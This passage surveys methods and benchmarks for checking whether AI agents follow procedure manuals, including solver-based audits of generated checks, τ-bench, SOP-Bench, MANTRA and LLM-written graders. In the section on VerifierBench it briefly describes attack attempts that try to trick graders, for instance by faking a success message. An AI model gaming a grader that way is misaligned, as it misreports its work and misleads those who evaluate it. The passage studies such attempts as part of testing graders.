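The check with `no_call` forbids any picker assignment that has a later inventory check. It catches the bad run but also fails an agent that checks the inventory again after assigning the picker, which the manual allows. `after(assign_warehouse_picker, check_inventory)` catches the bad run and permits the second check. With this constraint and the two required calls, the forward query has no solutions, and `precedes` is unnecessary.

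The missing case has little practical effect on this task, since few agents will assign a picker twice for one monitor. A limit of one assignment, which some generated tasks impose on other tools, would also exclude the run. The missing case matters more for procedures in which an agent repeats an action. For example, an agent might give one dose of a medicine before looking at the patient's record and a second dose after.

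### The backward query

Checks can also be too strict, so that they fail an agent for doing something the manual allows. The backward audit takes each check $c_j$ in turn and asks whether the model permits a trace that passes all the other checks and fails only this one:

$$\Phi_{\text{bwd},j}=M\wedge\bigwedge_{k\ne j}c_k\wedge\neg c_j.$$

If the solver finds such a trace, the audit flags the check. In the table above, the audit would flag the check with `no_call` because of the trace "check, assign, check".

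The audit can flag a correct check because the model doesn't include the user's goal. Suppose the list of checks for Maya's monitor consists of the two required calls, the `after` check and the ban on purchase orders. The audit flags only the requirement to assign a picker, since the model allows an agent to check the inventory and stop there. That requirement must stay on the list because Maya asked for a monitor.

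Other published tasks depend even more on this kind of decision. In one airline task, a customer asks which payment methods are on file, and the only check requires a call to `get_user_details`. The model permits an agent to do nothing, so by definition the audit flags this check. In a telecom task, the checks require the agent to fetch a customer's bills before resuming a suspended line. The printed model allows these calls in either order, and the printed passage of the manual does not require the bills first. The order probably comes from the customer, who asks the agent to find out why the line is down and then get it working, but no solver confirmed this reading.

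The audit also has a blind spot, because it looks for traces that fail exactly one check. Two checks that forbid the same thing protect each other. Anand and colleagues found tasks that allowed only one call to a tool, which the LLM had expressed with a pair of checks:

```
before(no_call(run_mineral_test), run_mineral_test)
after(no_call(run_mineral_test), run_mineral_test)
```

One constraint forbids a test before another test, and the other forbids a test after another test. Any run with two tests violates both, so neither can fail alone and the audit flags neither. The manual did not clearly limit the number of mineral tests, and the researchers removed the restriction by hand. They say this problem is hard for an LLM to resolve because it requires a detailed understanding of the procedure. That may be true, but the backward query as defined would not have flagged the restriction in the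 first place.

### How the loop repairs conflicts

Four tasks share each model, so one mistake in the model can cause conflicts in all of them. The repair loop therefore collects the conflicting traces from these tasks and asks an LLM judge whether they point to a common defect, such as a missing precondition. If so, the judge proposes a single change to the model, and the program reruns the forward search on the affected tasks.

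The loop treats any remaining conflict as a sign that the task's checks may be wrong. The judge receives the task, its checks and the conflicting trace, identifies the checks responsible and proposes changes only to those. The monitor task's `precedes` check came from this step.

The judge writes typed edits to the model or the checks, such as "add this condition to that tool's preconditions", and never edits solver formulas. Ordinary code applies the edits. Before accepting an edit, a validator tests whether the result is well formed, for example whether every precondition is a statement that can be true or false. If the LLM's output does not parse, the LLM gets the error message and tries again.

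The forward search and repairs run for at most five rounds. The backward audit runs next, and the judge decides whether to remove each flagged check. Tasks that still have conflicts go to a person, who sees the relevant passage, the conflicting trace and repairs that an LLM suggests. The loop cannot overwrite that person's changes without permission.

Within its limit of 16 calls, the solver determines exactly whether the two versions conflict in the way a query describes. It cannot determine which version matches the manual, so a wrong repair can also remove the conflict. In the monitor example, the judge could have deleted `inventory_checked` from the picker's preconditions, leaving only the precondition that the item is in stock, which is true throughout the task. The forward query would then have had no solutions, and the task would have passed even though both versions allowed an agent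 to skip the inventory check.

The loop also needs a capable LLM. Anand and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for every stage, and about half of the generated tasks passed within five rounds. In a development run with the open LLM Qwen3.6 (36 billion parameters), only 11 of 48 tasks passed within 13 rounds. Two smaller open LLMs often could not write valid models or checks, even when given error messages.

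### How many tasks survived

The researchers ran the pipeline on six manuals:

| Stage | Tasks left | Share of generated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 703 | 100% |
| Passed the forward search | 373 | 53% |
| Passed the backward audit | 297 | 42% |
| Kept after inspection | 285 | 41% |

Only the totals are reliable, because the paper's tables are inconsistent about how many tasks belong to each manual, and one table lists more airline tasks after the backward audit than before it.

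Most of the discarded tasks, 330 of them, failed to pass the forward search within five rounds. Anand and colleagues think many of them would have passed with more rounds. Losing more than half of the tasks matters little for a benchmark, because new ones are easy to generate. But a company that wants to enforce its manual cannot drop a rule just because two translations of it disagree.

The researchers read all 297 tasks that had passed both searches. Some tasks were trivial, such as those based on an introduction with no procedure. Others had checks that required a city name where the booking tool takes an airport code. The two versions can both use "New York" without a logical error in either, so the solver did not detect the problem. The researchers suggest that the pipeline could run a trace that satisfies both versions on the real tools, which would reveal such mismatches.

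### What agreement between two translations proves

If a task passes, the solver has shown that no trace of up to 16 calls satisfies all the checks while violating a precondition of a tool the checks mention. Passing is evidence of faithfulness to the manual only to the extent that the two translations go wrong in different ways. An LLM judge also approved every check that the audit flagged.

The two versions probably share some mistakes, because the same LLM writes both from the same passage and then judges their conflicts. Anand and colleagues report finding no validated task in which the LLM had made up the same thing in both versions. This is useful evidence because they looked at every task, but shared omissions are harder to notice than shared inventions.

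One published task seems to contain such an omission. Priya Nand asks for a laptop that is in stock, but she doesn't mention that it is. The checks require the agent to assign a picker and set the delivery options, and they forbid a purchase order and a visit to the legacy portal. Neither the checks nor the laptop model, which has the unused variable `inventory_checked`, requires an inventory check. An agent that correctly guesses that the laptop is in stock therefore passes both versions.

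Whether this is an error depends on how one reads the manual. The printed passage is headed "Inventory Check Logic" and begins with what to do if the item is in stock, but it contains no instruction to check. In Maya's task, the pipeline translated the same rule as requiring a check. The two readings cannot both be right, yet both tasks passed. The effect is probably small, because the laptop checks also require the item code HW-001, which is not in the request, so an agent most likely has to look something up anyway.

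Another shared gap came from the way the pipeline divides a manual. In a medical procedure, a passage on diabetes called for insulin or a food high in glucose, "for example, Cookies". A generated check accepted only cookies. A different passage lists corn, yogurt, cake and other suitable foods, but it was not in the sample from which the LLM wrote the two versions. The researchers noticed the problem and corrected the check. They reasonably attribute it to sampling. More generally, a solver cannot use one version to correct another if the text used to write both is missing the necessary sentence.

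Using a different LLM for each version might help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this happens more often with more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%. These figures probably overstate the problem for translation, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few ways to be wrong. But they suggest that models from different companies can misread a sentence the same way, especially when it has an obvious but incorrect interpretation.

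Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare each legal rule with its back-translation in their round-trip method. The meaning appeared to have changed in 16% of the rules that passed the solver's equivalence check and in 29% of those that failed. The measure is noisy, but it indicates that passing the check is evidence of a faithful translation and that a fair number of mistranslated rules still pass.

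In another experiment, GPT-5.2 translated and repaired traffic rules, and either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 identified which translation step had gone wrong. Using Claude for the diagnosis raised the share of rules that passed from 83% to 91%. Among the passing rules, the share that seemed to have changed in meaning fell only slightly, from 13.7% to 12.5%. The second model therefore made the translations agree more often, but their agreement was not much better evidence that a rule had kept its meaning. The experiment changed only the model that diagnosed conflicts, so it doesn't show what would happen if two different models wrote the two translations.

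According to *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), comparing several translations or translating a formula back into natural language cannot distinguish a faithful formula from an unfaithful one if the solver gives the same verdict on both.

### Ambiguous rules and discarded tasks

The 285 remaining tasks may not represent the manuals they came from. Anand and colleagues observed that conflicts the repair loop does not resolve arise mainly where the manual is ambiguous. They built tools for a person to settle such conflicts, but for the benchmark they discarded every task that needed this. The benchmark therefore probably underrepresents the unclear parts of the manuals, where an agent is perhaps most likely to go wrong.

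Under the procurement manual, the agent should place a priority order if new hardware would arrive in less than seven days. If it would take more than seven days, the agent should look for a refurbished unit first. The manual has no rule for exactly seven days. A formal model that copies the two conditions permits no purchase order in that case, but an LLM writing checks for the task might well require a priority order. The solver would then report a conflict that the passage doesn't resolve.

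Work on medical devices supports the link between disagreement and ambiguity. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine several times. A solver found that the resulting formulas differed in meaning for 12 of the requirements. In their illustration, the translations differed on whether a permitted temperature range includes its endpoints, 33°C and 40°C. The solver returned these temperatures as examples, and the LLM used them to rewrite the sentence.

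After rewriting, all 12 requirements produced consistent formulas, but the LLM may have chosen a reading that the machine's designers did not intend. If they meant to exclude 40°C and the rewritten requirement includes it, every later translation will contain the same wrong limit. Hall and Eiers reduce this risk by showing the rewritten requirement to the user, who can change it.

Accuracy figures also depend on which examples are selected for testing. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a related method for temporal logic, in which several generators write formulas and a program uses the differences in meaning between them to guide the generators toward one formula. The method reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on the two strictest test sets, after the researchers had removed 48% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Removing faulty examples is reasonable when comparing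 methods, but real manuals contain ambiguities, so these figures may not apply to them.

The discarded tasks may be the most useful output of the process for a company. Each comes with a passage from the manual and a short sequence of tool calls that one reading of the passage allows and another forbids. Without learning formal logic, the manual's owner can decide whether the sequence should be allowed, then rewrite the passage for both staff and agents.

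## Benchmarks and realistic test environments

Testing an agent requires tasks and tools as well as checks. A compliance benchmark has four parts: a manual, working tools over a database, a set of tasks, and a grader that decides whether each run followed the manual.

These parts must be consistent with each other. The checks for Maya Torres's request forbid a purchase order, so the warehouse database must list the Dell monitor as in stock. Otherwise, an agent that follows the manual will order one and the grader will fail it. The inventory tool must also look up the item the agent names. If it returns "in stock" for every query, an agent that looks up a keyboard by mistake will never find out.

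The main benchmarks differ in the settings they cover and the sources of their tasks. In τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, agents handle customer-service requests. SOPBench, which Li and colleagues released in March 2025 as AgentOrca, covers similar services, including banking and healthcare. Nandi, Datta and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, based a separate benchmark, *SOP-Bench* (2025), on standard operating procedures (SOPs) from industry. Anand and colleagues generated *MANTRA*'s tasks automatically from manuals.

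| Benchmark | Manuals | Tasks | Tools | What the grader examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench and τ²-bench | Policies of about 1,200 to 3,700 words | 165 in τ-bench; τ²-bench added 114 for telecom | Working tools, some of them for the customer | Mostly the final database |
| SOPBench | Service rules in seven domains | Over 900 | Working tools | Constraints written by hand as code |
| SOP-Bench | 13 procedures of about 650 to 4,500 tokens (word fragments) | 2,411 | Mock tools with stored results | Outputs, compared with stored answers |
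| MANTRA | Six manuals of 566 to 16,644 words | 285 | Working tools | Checks on the trace |

### Simulated customers and hand-written constraints

In τ-bench, an LLM plays the customer, following private instructions about what the customer wants. It reveals these wants during the conversation, so the agent has to ask questions and get consent before it acts. The grader then compares the final database with the expected one. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks in 2024. Newer models do far better, and the best complete nearly all of the telecom tasks.

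The customer in those telecom tasks also has tools. For example, only the customer can change settings on their phone, so the agent has to give instructions and then find out whether the customer followed them. A grader for such a task has to identify which tool calls are the customer's and which of them the policy allows.

SOPBench tests whether agents follow the procedure itself. It states each constraint twice, in words for the agent and as code for the grader. The code makes the verdicts repeatable, but Anand and colleagues point out that people have to build the constraints and the test environment by hand for each new domain.

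Some of SOPBench is already fairly easy for mid-sized models. When Anand and colleagues ran it for *MENTOR*, the open model Qwen3.6-27B completed 82% of 51 banking tasks and 87% of 39 healthcare tasks in all five attempts. The smaller Qwen3-8B managed 37% and 23%, and Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, did not complete any task all five times. These two domains are useful for separating small models but leave little room to distinguish the strongest ones.

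### Stored answers in SOP-Bench

For *SOP-Bench*, industry experts wrote the first version of each procedure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then revised the text and generated the data and the tools' code, and experts reviewed the results. The procedures cover work such as patient intake, aircraft inspection and the classification of dangerous goods. Because real procedures are usually messy, some of the benchmark's procedures include irrelevant details or tools that resemble the right one.

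Nandi and colleagues stored the expected inputs and outputs of every tool call in advance. Mock tools return these outputs, so every run uses the same data and no outside service can fail halfway through. The main score is the share of tasks whose result matches the stored answer.

Claude 4 Opus (2025) had the best average score, 72.4%, in a ReAct loop, where the model writes out its reasoning between tool calls. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 63.3% in the same loop. Nandi and colleagues sensibly warn that a newer model is not always better, but their evidence is thin. In a simpler loop that only passes tool calls back and forth, the five Sonnet and Opus models from Claude 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all scored between 66.4% and 68.2%. The choice of loop could matter much more than the version. On aircraft inspection, Claude 4 Opus scored 45% in the simple loop and 97% in the ReAct loop.

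SOP-Bench's grader also doesn't check tool arguments, so runs that registered patients with the wrong values could pass. Anand and colleagues therefore left SOP-Bench out of *MENTOR*'s main results.

The flaw arises because the mock tool returns a stored result whatever the input, whereas a real registration system would reject an invalid insurance status or record the wrong one. The flaw may do less damage in other procedures. If a tool looks up a patient's number by name, the wrong name returns the wrong number, and the final answer will then usually be wrong too.

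SOP-Bench also reports its highest scores on patient intake, where Claude 4.1 Opus reached 100% in both loops. A strong model probably copies the lookup results correctly, but the score does not measure this. The fix looks simple, since the data already include the expected inputs and a grader could compare them with the agent's arguments. Nandi and colleagues suggest measuring tool-call accuracy in future work. The version of *SOP-Bench* that Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) presented at the KDD conference in August 2026 has the same number of tasks and the same headline scores as their February revision.

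### Drawing tasks from a long manual

Experts can think of good test cases for a three-page procedure, but for a manual with hundreds of rules, they will probably write many tasks about the familiar chapters and none about the rest. Anand and colleagues automate the choice of test cases.

First, a program splits the manual into pieces at its headings. This gives 121 pieces for the airline cabin-safety manual and 12 for the operations manual, which includes Maya's procurement rules. An LLM then reads each piece alongside the table of contents and looks for references to other pieces, including unstated ones. For example, a passage on treating diabetes depends on the list of high-glucose foods. The pieces and their links form a dependence graph.

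A sampler then picks two to four pieces for each group of tasks. It counts how often it has used each piece and favours those used least. By default, it starts from a rarely used piece and adds linked neighbours. It picks a piece from a distant part of the manual only when this improves coverage more than another neighbour would.

Next, an LLM selects the tools relevant to the sampled text and writes four scenarios. Each scenario has a request and fixed values for the facts that matter, such as whether the monitor is in stock. The values the agent can look up go into the database, and the rest go into the request.

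The links make the requests more natural. In one sample, the default method chose two neighbouring sections on hazard reports, which led to a request from an employee whose galley cart had broken loose during boarding and bruised a flight attendant. A random sampler combined sections on bomb handling, rapid decompression, turbulence, passengers with disabilities and the final descent. The LLM turned these into a request about a passenger with a cane who, during the descent into Boston, insists on staying in an exit row next to a child in a car seat. Anand and colleagues find such requests contrived, but useful for testing how an agent handles unrelated duties at once. On the operations manual, all the methods produced similar tasks because the manual had so few pieces to choose from.

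The coverage counter goes up whenever the sampler picks a piece, even if no task tests the rules in it. More than half of the generated tasks later failed validation or inspection, so a rule can count as covered and have no test in the final benchmark. The sampler can also leave out a linked piece, which caused the faulty check that accepted only cookies.

The manuals vary in realism. The cabin-safety manual is a compendium by the Flight Safety Foundation. The researchers describe the operations manual as synthetic. Three other manuals are the τ²-bench policies. The medical procedure is the doctor's guide from a fan wiki for the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*. A game guide is a reasonable test of whether an agent can follow instructions, and models are less likely to know its rules already, but its short, tidy entries aren't much like hospital protocols.

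### Long manuals and complicated tools

Agents receive the whole manual with each request, so one might expect the 16,644-word cabin-safety manual to be the hardest. It wasn't. The following table gives the results of two small open models from Anand and colleagues' original experiment, ordered by the average number of arguments per tool:

| Manual | Words | Tools | Arguments per tool | Qwen3-8B: Pass@1 / Pass^5 | Gemma 4 (8B): Pass@1 / Pass^5 |
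|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin safety | 16,644 | 148 | 1.09 | 55% / 43% | 56% / 43% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 1,338 | 23 | 1.26 | 53% / 23% | 58% / 49% |
| Telecom | 3,715 | 13 | 1.85 | 40% / 29% | 54% / 39% |
| Operations | 566 | 20 | 2.40 | 33% / 15% | 49% / 38% |
| Retail | 1,158 | 16 | 2.44 | 28% / 18% | 29% / 11% |
| Airline | 1,313 | 14 | 2.57 | 39% / 27% | 49% / 34% |

Anand and colleagues conclude that the τ²-bench manuals are harder because their tools are more complicated. One airline tool takes 11 arguments, while no cabin-safety tool takes more than four. The number of arguments seems to explain the scores better than the manual's origin does. The operations manual is not from τ²-bench, but it also has complicated tools. Qwen3-8B scored lower on it than on the airline and telecom manuals, and Gemma 4 scored about the same on it as on the airline manual.

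With only six manuals, other explanations remain possible. The average number of checks per task ranged from 2.8 to 6.2 across the manuals, and a run is more likely to pass when there are fewer checks. The cabin-safety tools also have very descriptive names. In one task, a passenger keeps shouting and refuses to stow a bag, and the required tools include `notify_pic_of_unruly_passenger` and `attempt_unruly_passenger_deescalation`, where "pic" is the pilot in command. An agent could probably guess most of the required calls from the list of tools without finding the right page of the manual. Running the same tasks without the manual would show how much the names help.

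The number of tools can matter when they are hard to tell apart. Nandi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a video-annotation procedure with six relevant tools and 20 distractors. It completed 20.8% of the tasks with the distractors and 37% without them. Several distractors did nearly the same job as the right tool. The 148 cabin-safety tools, by contrast, mostly do clearly different things.

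### How much the scores depend on the setup

Anand and colleagues later reran four of the six manuals for *MENTOR*. The figures below are for agents without a runtime guard and again give Pass@1 followed by Pass^5:

| Agent | Operations (47 tasks) | Sneaky Sasquatch (43) | Retail (57) | Airline (44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% / 6% | 48% / 21% | 12% / 5% | 24% / 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% / 45% | 48% / 33% | 31% / 11% | 46% / 36% |
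| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 63% / 51% | 41% / 23% | 35% / 16% | 46% / 34% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72% / 60% | 67% / 53% | 46% / 21% | 63% / 52% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72% / 62% | 71% / 49% | 39% / 21% | 47% / 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% / 64% | 71% / 58% | 29% / 23% | 67% / 55% |

None of these six agents is reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on operations, but it complied in all five attempts on only 64% of those tasks. All six are small or mid-sized models, so the scores don't show what the strongest agents of late 2026 can do.

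The two experiments also gave different results for the same models. Qwen3-8B complied in 33% of its operations runs in the original experiment and 62% in the rerun, while Gemma 4's Pass^5 on Sneaky Sasquatch fell from 49% to 23%. Another table in *MENTOR* gives 42% for the same model, manual and number of tasks. Random task selection cannot explain such gaps, because the number of tasks is the same each time and the tasks appear to be the same. The software that runs the agent, its settings and ordinary randomness probably all contribute. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better unless both ran in the same setup.

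### Can an LLM write the grader?

Writing graders by hand is slow. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well LLMs can write them instead. They gave a model the instruction and environment that an agent would receive and asked it to write a program that returns pass or fail for any attempt. They then ran each program on hidden attempts whose correct verdicts they knew.

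The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 attempts. Besides one reference solution per task, there are 1,344 variants that are also valid, such as solutions that reach the same result by a different route. The invalid attempts consist of 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 attacks, which try to trick the grader by, for instance, faking a success message. A grader's score is

$$\text{score}=\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-100,$$

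where TPR is the percentage of valid attempts it accepts and TNR the percentage of invalid attempts it rejects, both averaged over tasks. A perfect grader scores 100. One that rejects everything scores 0, because its TPR is 0 and its TNR is 100.

All 19 models rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid attempts but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best score in the common setup, about 62, accepting 67% of valid attempts and rejecting 95% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54 in that setup, but its score of 66 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, was the best overall.

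The results were worst on tasks that resemble office work. The models' graders accepted only 28% of valid attempts on average when they had to judge an agent's interactions or the final state of an environment, as in τ²-bench. They accepted 79% when they only had to compare tool calls and arguments.

Yin and colleagues traced some of the grading mistakes to conditions the task never imposed. In a banking task from τ²-bench, GPT-6 Astra left a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes off its list of permitted tools, and the grader rejected all nine valid attempts because they included that lookup. In a retail task, a grader used a keyword list to find a customer's office items, but the list lacked "headphones". Three banking graders failed valid attempts in which the customer made a call that the policy allowed.

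In detailed records for nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from graders that failed every attempt at their task. This is encouraging because a single run known to be correct would expose the fault. The models could test their graders before submitting them, but often did so badly. Of 16 faulty graders that Yin and colleagues examined closely, eight had passed tests only on solutions that happened to meet the grader's unjustified condition. The models submitted the other eight even though those graders had never accepted a complete valid solution.

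*MANTRA*'s checks are partly protected against this, since their small grammar leaves less room for invented conditions and the solver looks for checks that are too strict. They can still be wrong. In one published task, the agent is asked to give a patient called Lena Cross eye drops for an irritation, but an examination finds a faint glow. According to the manual, a glow means radiation poisoning, which calls for anti-radiation medication. The printed checks instead require the agent to give her "bed_rest" as a medicine. An agent that followed the printed passage of the manual would fail, so some of the low scores on *MANTRA* may be due to faulty checks.

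### Testing the graders that people wrote

The graders that come with established benchmarks have errors too. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their initial 267 tasks (17%) because of confirmed defects in the original materials. They removed all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, which test command-line work, 35 of them because the grader counted skipped tests as passed. None of the 45 came from τ²-bench.

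Their audit has six parts:

- They run the grader on every attempt and compare its verdict with the expected one.
- They run it again from the same starting state to see whether the verdict changes.
- They record which version of the grader and of the attempt produced each verdict.
- They look for attempts that appear identical to the grader but should get opposite verdicts.
- They make sure that the test attempts would expose a grader that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference solution.
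- They remove or alter one condition in the grader at a time and make sure that at least one verdict changes.

The last step, mutation testing, comes from software engineering and tests the collection of attempts more than the grader. If deleting the rule about insurance status changes no verdict, no attempt in the collection tests that rule.

Running attempts with known correct verdicts through the grader would have exposed the flaw in SOP-Bench. For example, if someone had taken a correct patient-intake run, changed the insurance status in the registration call, and labeled the result invalid, the grader would still have passed it. But such an audit finds only the errors that someone thinks to include. Yin and colleagues also note that agreement between a grader and the expected verdicts does not prove that either is right.

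### The case for LLM judges

An LLM judge reads a run directly, so nobody has to anticipate every permitted lookup. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the weakness of such judges comes from how people read their scores. A judge usually gives each run a whole-number score, so different runs often tie, as they did in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench.

Before an LLM writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. An ordinary judge keeps only the most likely one. Kwok and colleagues calculate the average instead. On a scale from 1 to 20, this is

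$$\bar{s}=\sum_{s=1}^{20}s\,P(s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of score *s*. The judge does this several times for each of several criteria, and the run's final score is the mean of all the results.

Suppose the judge gives one run a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40% chance of a 16, and another run a 90% chance of a 15 and a 10% chance of a 14. An ordinary judge reports 15 for both, but the averages are 15.4 and 14.9, so the first run scores higher.

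The improvement is modest. Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to compare successful and failed runs of the same task. The judge preferred the successful run 73.1% of the time with the coarsest scores and 77.5% with 20 score levels. Combining three criteria raised this to 78.3%, which still leaves roughly one comparison in five where it preferred the failed run. Some of these apparent errors may be errors in the labels, if Terminal-Bench's problem with skipped tests affects these tasks.

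One of their examples is close to procedural compliance. Two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other made a new database and never compared the outputs on the original one. The judge detected the missing comparison, although no rule mentioned comparing outputs.

The method's strongest results come from choosing the best of several runs, for instance on coding tasks and on MedAgentBench, a medical-records benchmark, where it reached 73.3%. The main problem for compliance is deciding whether a run broke a rule, and the method does not solve it. If every run skipped a required check, the method would still pick one. It could help to choose among runs that have already passed a set of checks, where a wrong choice would do less harm.

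### What realistic environments add

A benchmark with a perfect grader can still be much easier than the real job, where tools often return prose. A supplier might write that a monitor "should reach you by Thursday if the lorry gets through", and the agent has to decide whether that counts as less than seven days. Fixed scenarios are useful because the task writer knows the right answer whatever the wording. In Lena Cross's case, the agent has to match a description of her symptoms to an entry in the manual, but a program can grade the treatment without interpreting any text.

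The simulated customers in τ-bench can change their minds, as real people do, but *MANTRA* and SOP-Bench give the agent the whole request at the start. When Anand and colleagues adapted the retail policy, which requires the customer's consent, one request included "I already confirm this address change". Giving the whole request at the start removes much of the difficulty. It also keeps the grading simple, because if a customer could withdraw the request, an agent that correctly stopped would fail the checks written for it.

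A tool call can return an error even though the action succeeded. For example, a booking call may time out after the airline has recorded the booking, and an agent that retries without checking may book two seats. Benchmarks that use stored results, such as SOP-Bench, cannot reproduce this situation. Testing it would require a tool that sometimes completes the action but still returns an error, and a grader that does not penalize the agent for the error itself.

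Some actions cannot be undone, but benchmarks reset the database before every run, so mistakes have no lasting effect. A grader that examines only the final state may pass an agent that cancels the wrong order and then recreates it. Checks on the trace can treat the cancellation itself as a violation. Anand and colleagues also consider it appropriate to limit a task's medicine and surgery tools to one call, so that an agent can't treat a patient by trial and error.

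When instructions conflict, a benchmark has to decide which one takes priority. In *HANDBOOK.md*, the benchmark of office tasks by Panavas and colleagues, the handbook overrules the request. In one *MANTRA* task, the request takes priority. It is only for a diagnosis, while the manual's procedure includes giving the patient food after the tests. To pass the checks, the agent must run the tests and give the patient nothing. Both choices are defensible, but an agent can't be expected to guess which one the grader uses, so the manual or the task has to state it.

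Finally, companies revise their manuals. SOP-Bench has two versions of a procedure for detecting abuse of referral bonuses, one with three tools and three possible outcomes and the other with six tools and seven possible penalties. Claude 4 Opus scored at least 95% on both, although it took 34% to 52% longer on the harder one. Nandi and colleagues used the pair to study complexity, and each agent saw only one version at a time. A test of revision would take an agent that still had examples or notes from the old manual and give it cases where the old and new rules lead to different results.

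## Diagnosing failures and training on them

A single pass or fail doesn't show a developer what an agent did wrong. If an agent fails Maya Torres's monitor task, it may have skipped the inventory check, ordered a monitor the warehouse already had, or done nothing, and each fault needs a different repair. A run that passes can also contain faults. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Cao et al., 2026) reports procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes. Checks on the trace return a separate verdict for each requirement. Developers can count these verdicts to see which requirements an agent breaks most often, and training software can turn them into a reward.

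### What agents get wrong on MANTRA

Anand and colleagues ran six small and mid-sized models five times on each of *MANTRA*'s 285 tasks and sorted the 10,895 failed checks by cause:

| Cause | Failed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The trace lacks a required call | 6,349 | 58% |
| The trace contains a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The trace lacks the anchor of an ordering check | 2,006 | 18% |
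| The calls are in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| Every alternative in an `or` check fails | 105 | 1% |

Missing required calls were the largest group of failures for every model and every manual. Most of the tools that models failed to call were lookups, such as item details in the retail tasks (615 failed checks) and the inventory check in the operations tasks (449). Anand and colleagues conclude that the benchmark largely measures whether models look up the facts before they change anything.

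In these counts, a required call is missing unless the agent made it with the right arguments, so an agent that looked up the wrong item is grouped with one that looked up nothing. One mistake can also fail several checks. For example, an agent that skips the inventory check for Maya's monitor fails both the required-call check and the `precedes` check, and the table lists the two failures under different causes.

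The breakdown still points to different repairs. In the three customer-service manuals, the most common forbidden call was a transfer to a human (224 failed checks), so those agents gave up too early. In the operations manual, it was an unwarranted purchase order (178). Other runs failed without a wrong call. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open 20.9-billion-parameter model, left no readable trace in 23.4% of its operations runs, which suggests a problem with the software around the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered in prose without calling a tool in 21% of its failed cabin-safety runs.

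### Writing before reading

To measure the habit directly, Anand and colleagues counted the runs in which an agent called a tool that changes something before any tool that looks something up. They call the share of such runs the premature-write rate:

| Manual | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 (8B) | GPT-OSS (21B) | Qwen3 (8B) | Qwen3.6 (36B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin safety | 35.2% | 66.3% | 56.5% | 65.1% | 38.1% |
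| Sneaky Sasquatch | 25.1% | 69.8% | 19.1% | 62.8% | 29.8% |
| Airline | 4.5% | 15.5% | 31.4% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Telecom | 38.1% | 40.6% | 20.0% | 34.2% | 20.0% |

On the retail tasks, the number of lookups seems to matter more than whether a model writes first. In the retail runs that passed, Qwen3.6 averaged 4.13 lookups, while the other models averaged between 1.84 and 2.56. Anand and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.6 had the best scores on the airline and retail tasks because it never wrote first on them. The table doesn't support this explanation for retail, where Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 also never wrote first but complied in only about 29% of their runs.

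Writing first can also be correct. For example, a flight attendant dealing with an unruly passenger should tell the pilot promptly, and the call that notifies the pilot may count as a write. Some of the high cabin-safety rates may therefore reflect correct behaviour.

One retail task shows how little the first call can reveal. A customer asks to swap item 7210 for item 7216 on an order and to charge the difference to a stored card. Qwen3.6 passed all five attempts with six lookups:

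1. the customer's account number, found by email address
2. the customer's details
3. the order
4. item 7210
5. item 7216
6. the product

It then changed nothing, because the order was no longer in a state the manual allows agents to modify. Qwen3 (8B) and Gemma 4 failed all five attempts with the same two calls, looking up the order and immediately modifying it.

Neither run counts as a premature write, since one lookup came first. The checks requiring the item lookups failed, as did the one forbidding the modification. Anand and colleagues present the case as a lack of lookups, but that may be only part of the problem. The retail manual lists status among an order's attributes, so the single lookup that both models made probably returned the status that ruled out the change. If so, the models ignored it, and training them to make more lookups would not be enough. A developer would have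 to read the tool's reply to find out, and *MANTRA*'s traces don't record replies.

### Twelve workflows made of arithmetic

Elkoussy and Perez built the *AgentLTL* benchmark to test procedure-following in isolation. Each prompt states its procedure in full, so the agent has no manual to search. The tools do integer arithmetic and have names such as `tool_b`, so the agent can't guess the next step from a name or from general knowledge.

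The procedures follow 12 templates, which include loops, branches, nested loops and lists whose items need separate processing. Each template has five difficulty levels, which lengthen the task without changing its structure. For every task, a program carries out the procedure and records the gold trace, a correct sequence of 2 to 50 calls. It then uses this trace to derive the six layers of constraints for the compliance score.

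In one easy task, the first tool returns the numbers 8, 2 and 46. The agent must pass even numbers to `tool_b` and odd ones to `tool_c`, then add up the results with `tool_d`. All three numbers are even, and `tool_b` returns 11 each time, so the answer is 33 and the gold trace has five calls.

Seven open models from 2025 and 2026 each completed 360 runs. The columns for the layers give the share of constraints that passed:

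| Model | Choice of branch | Whole sequence | Order of pairs | Number of calls | Exact arguments | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
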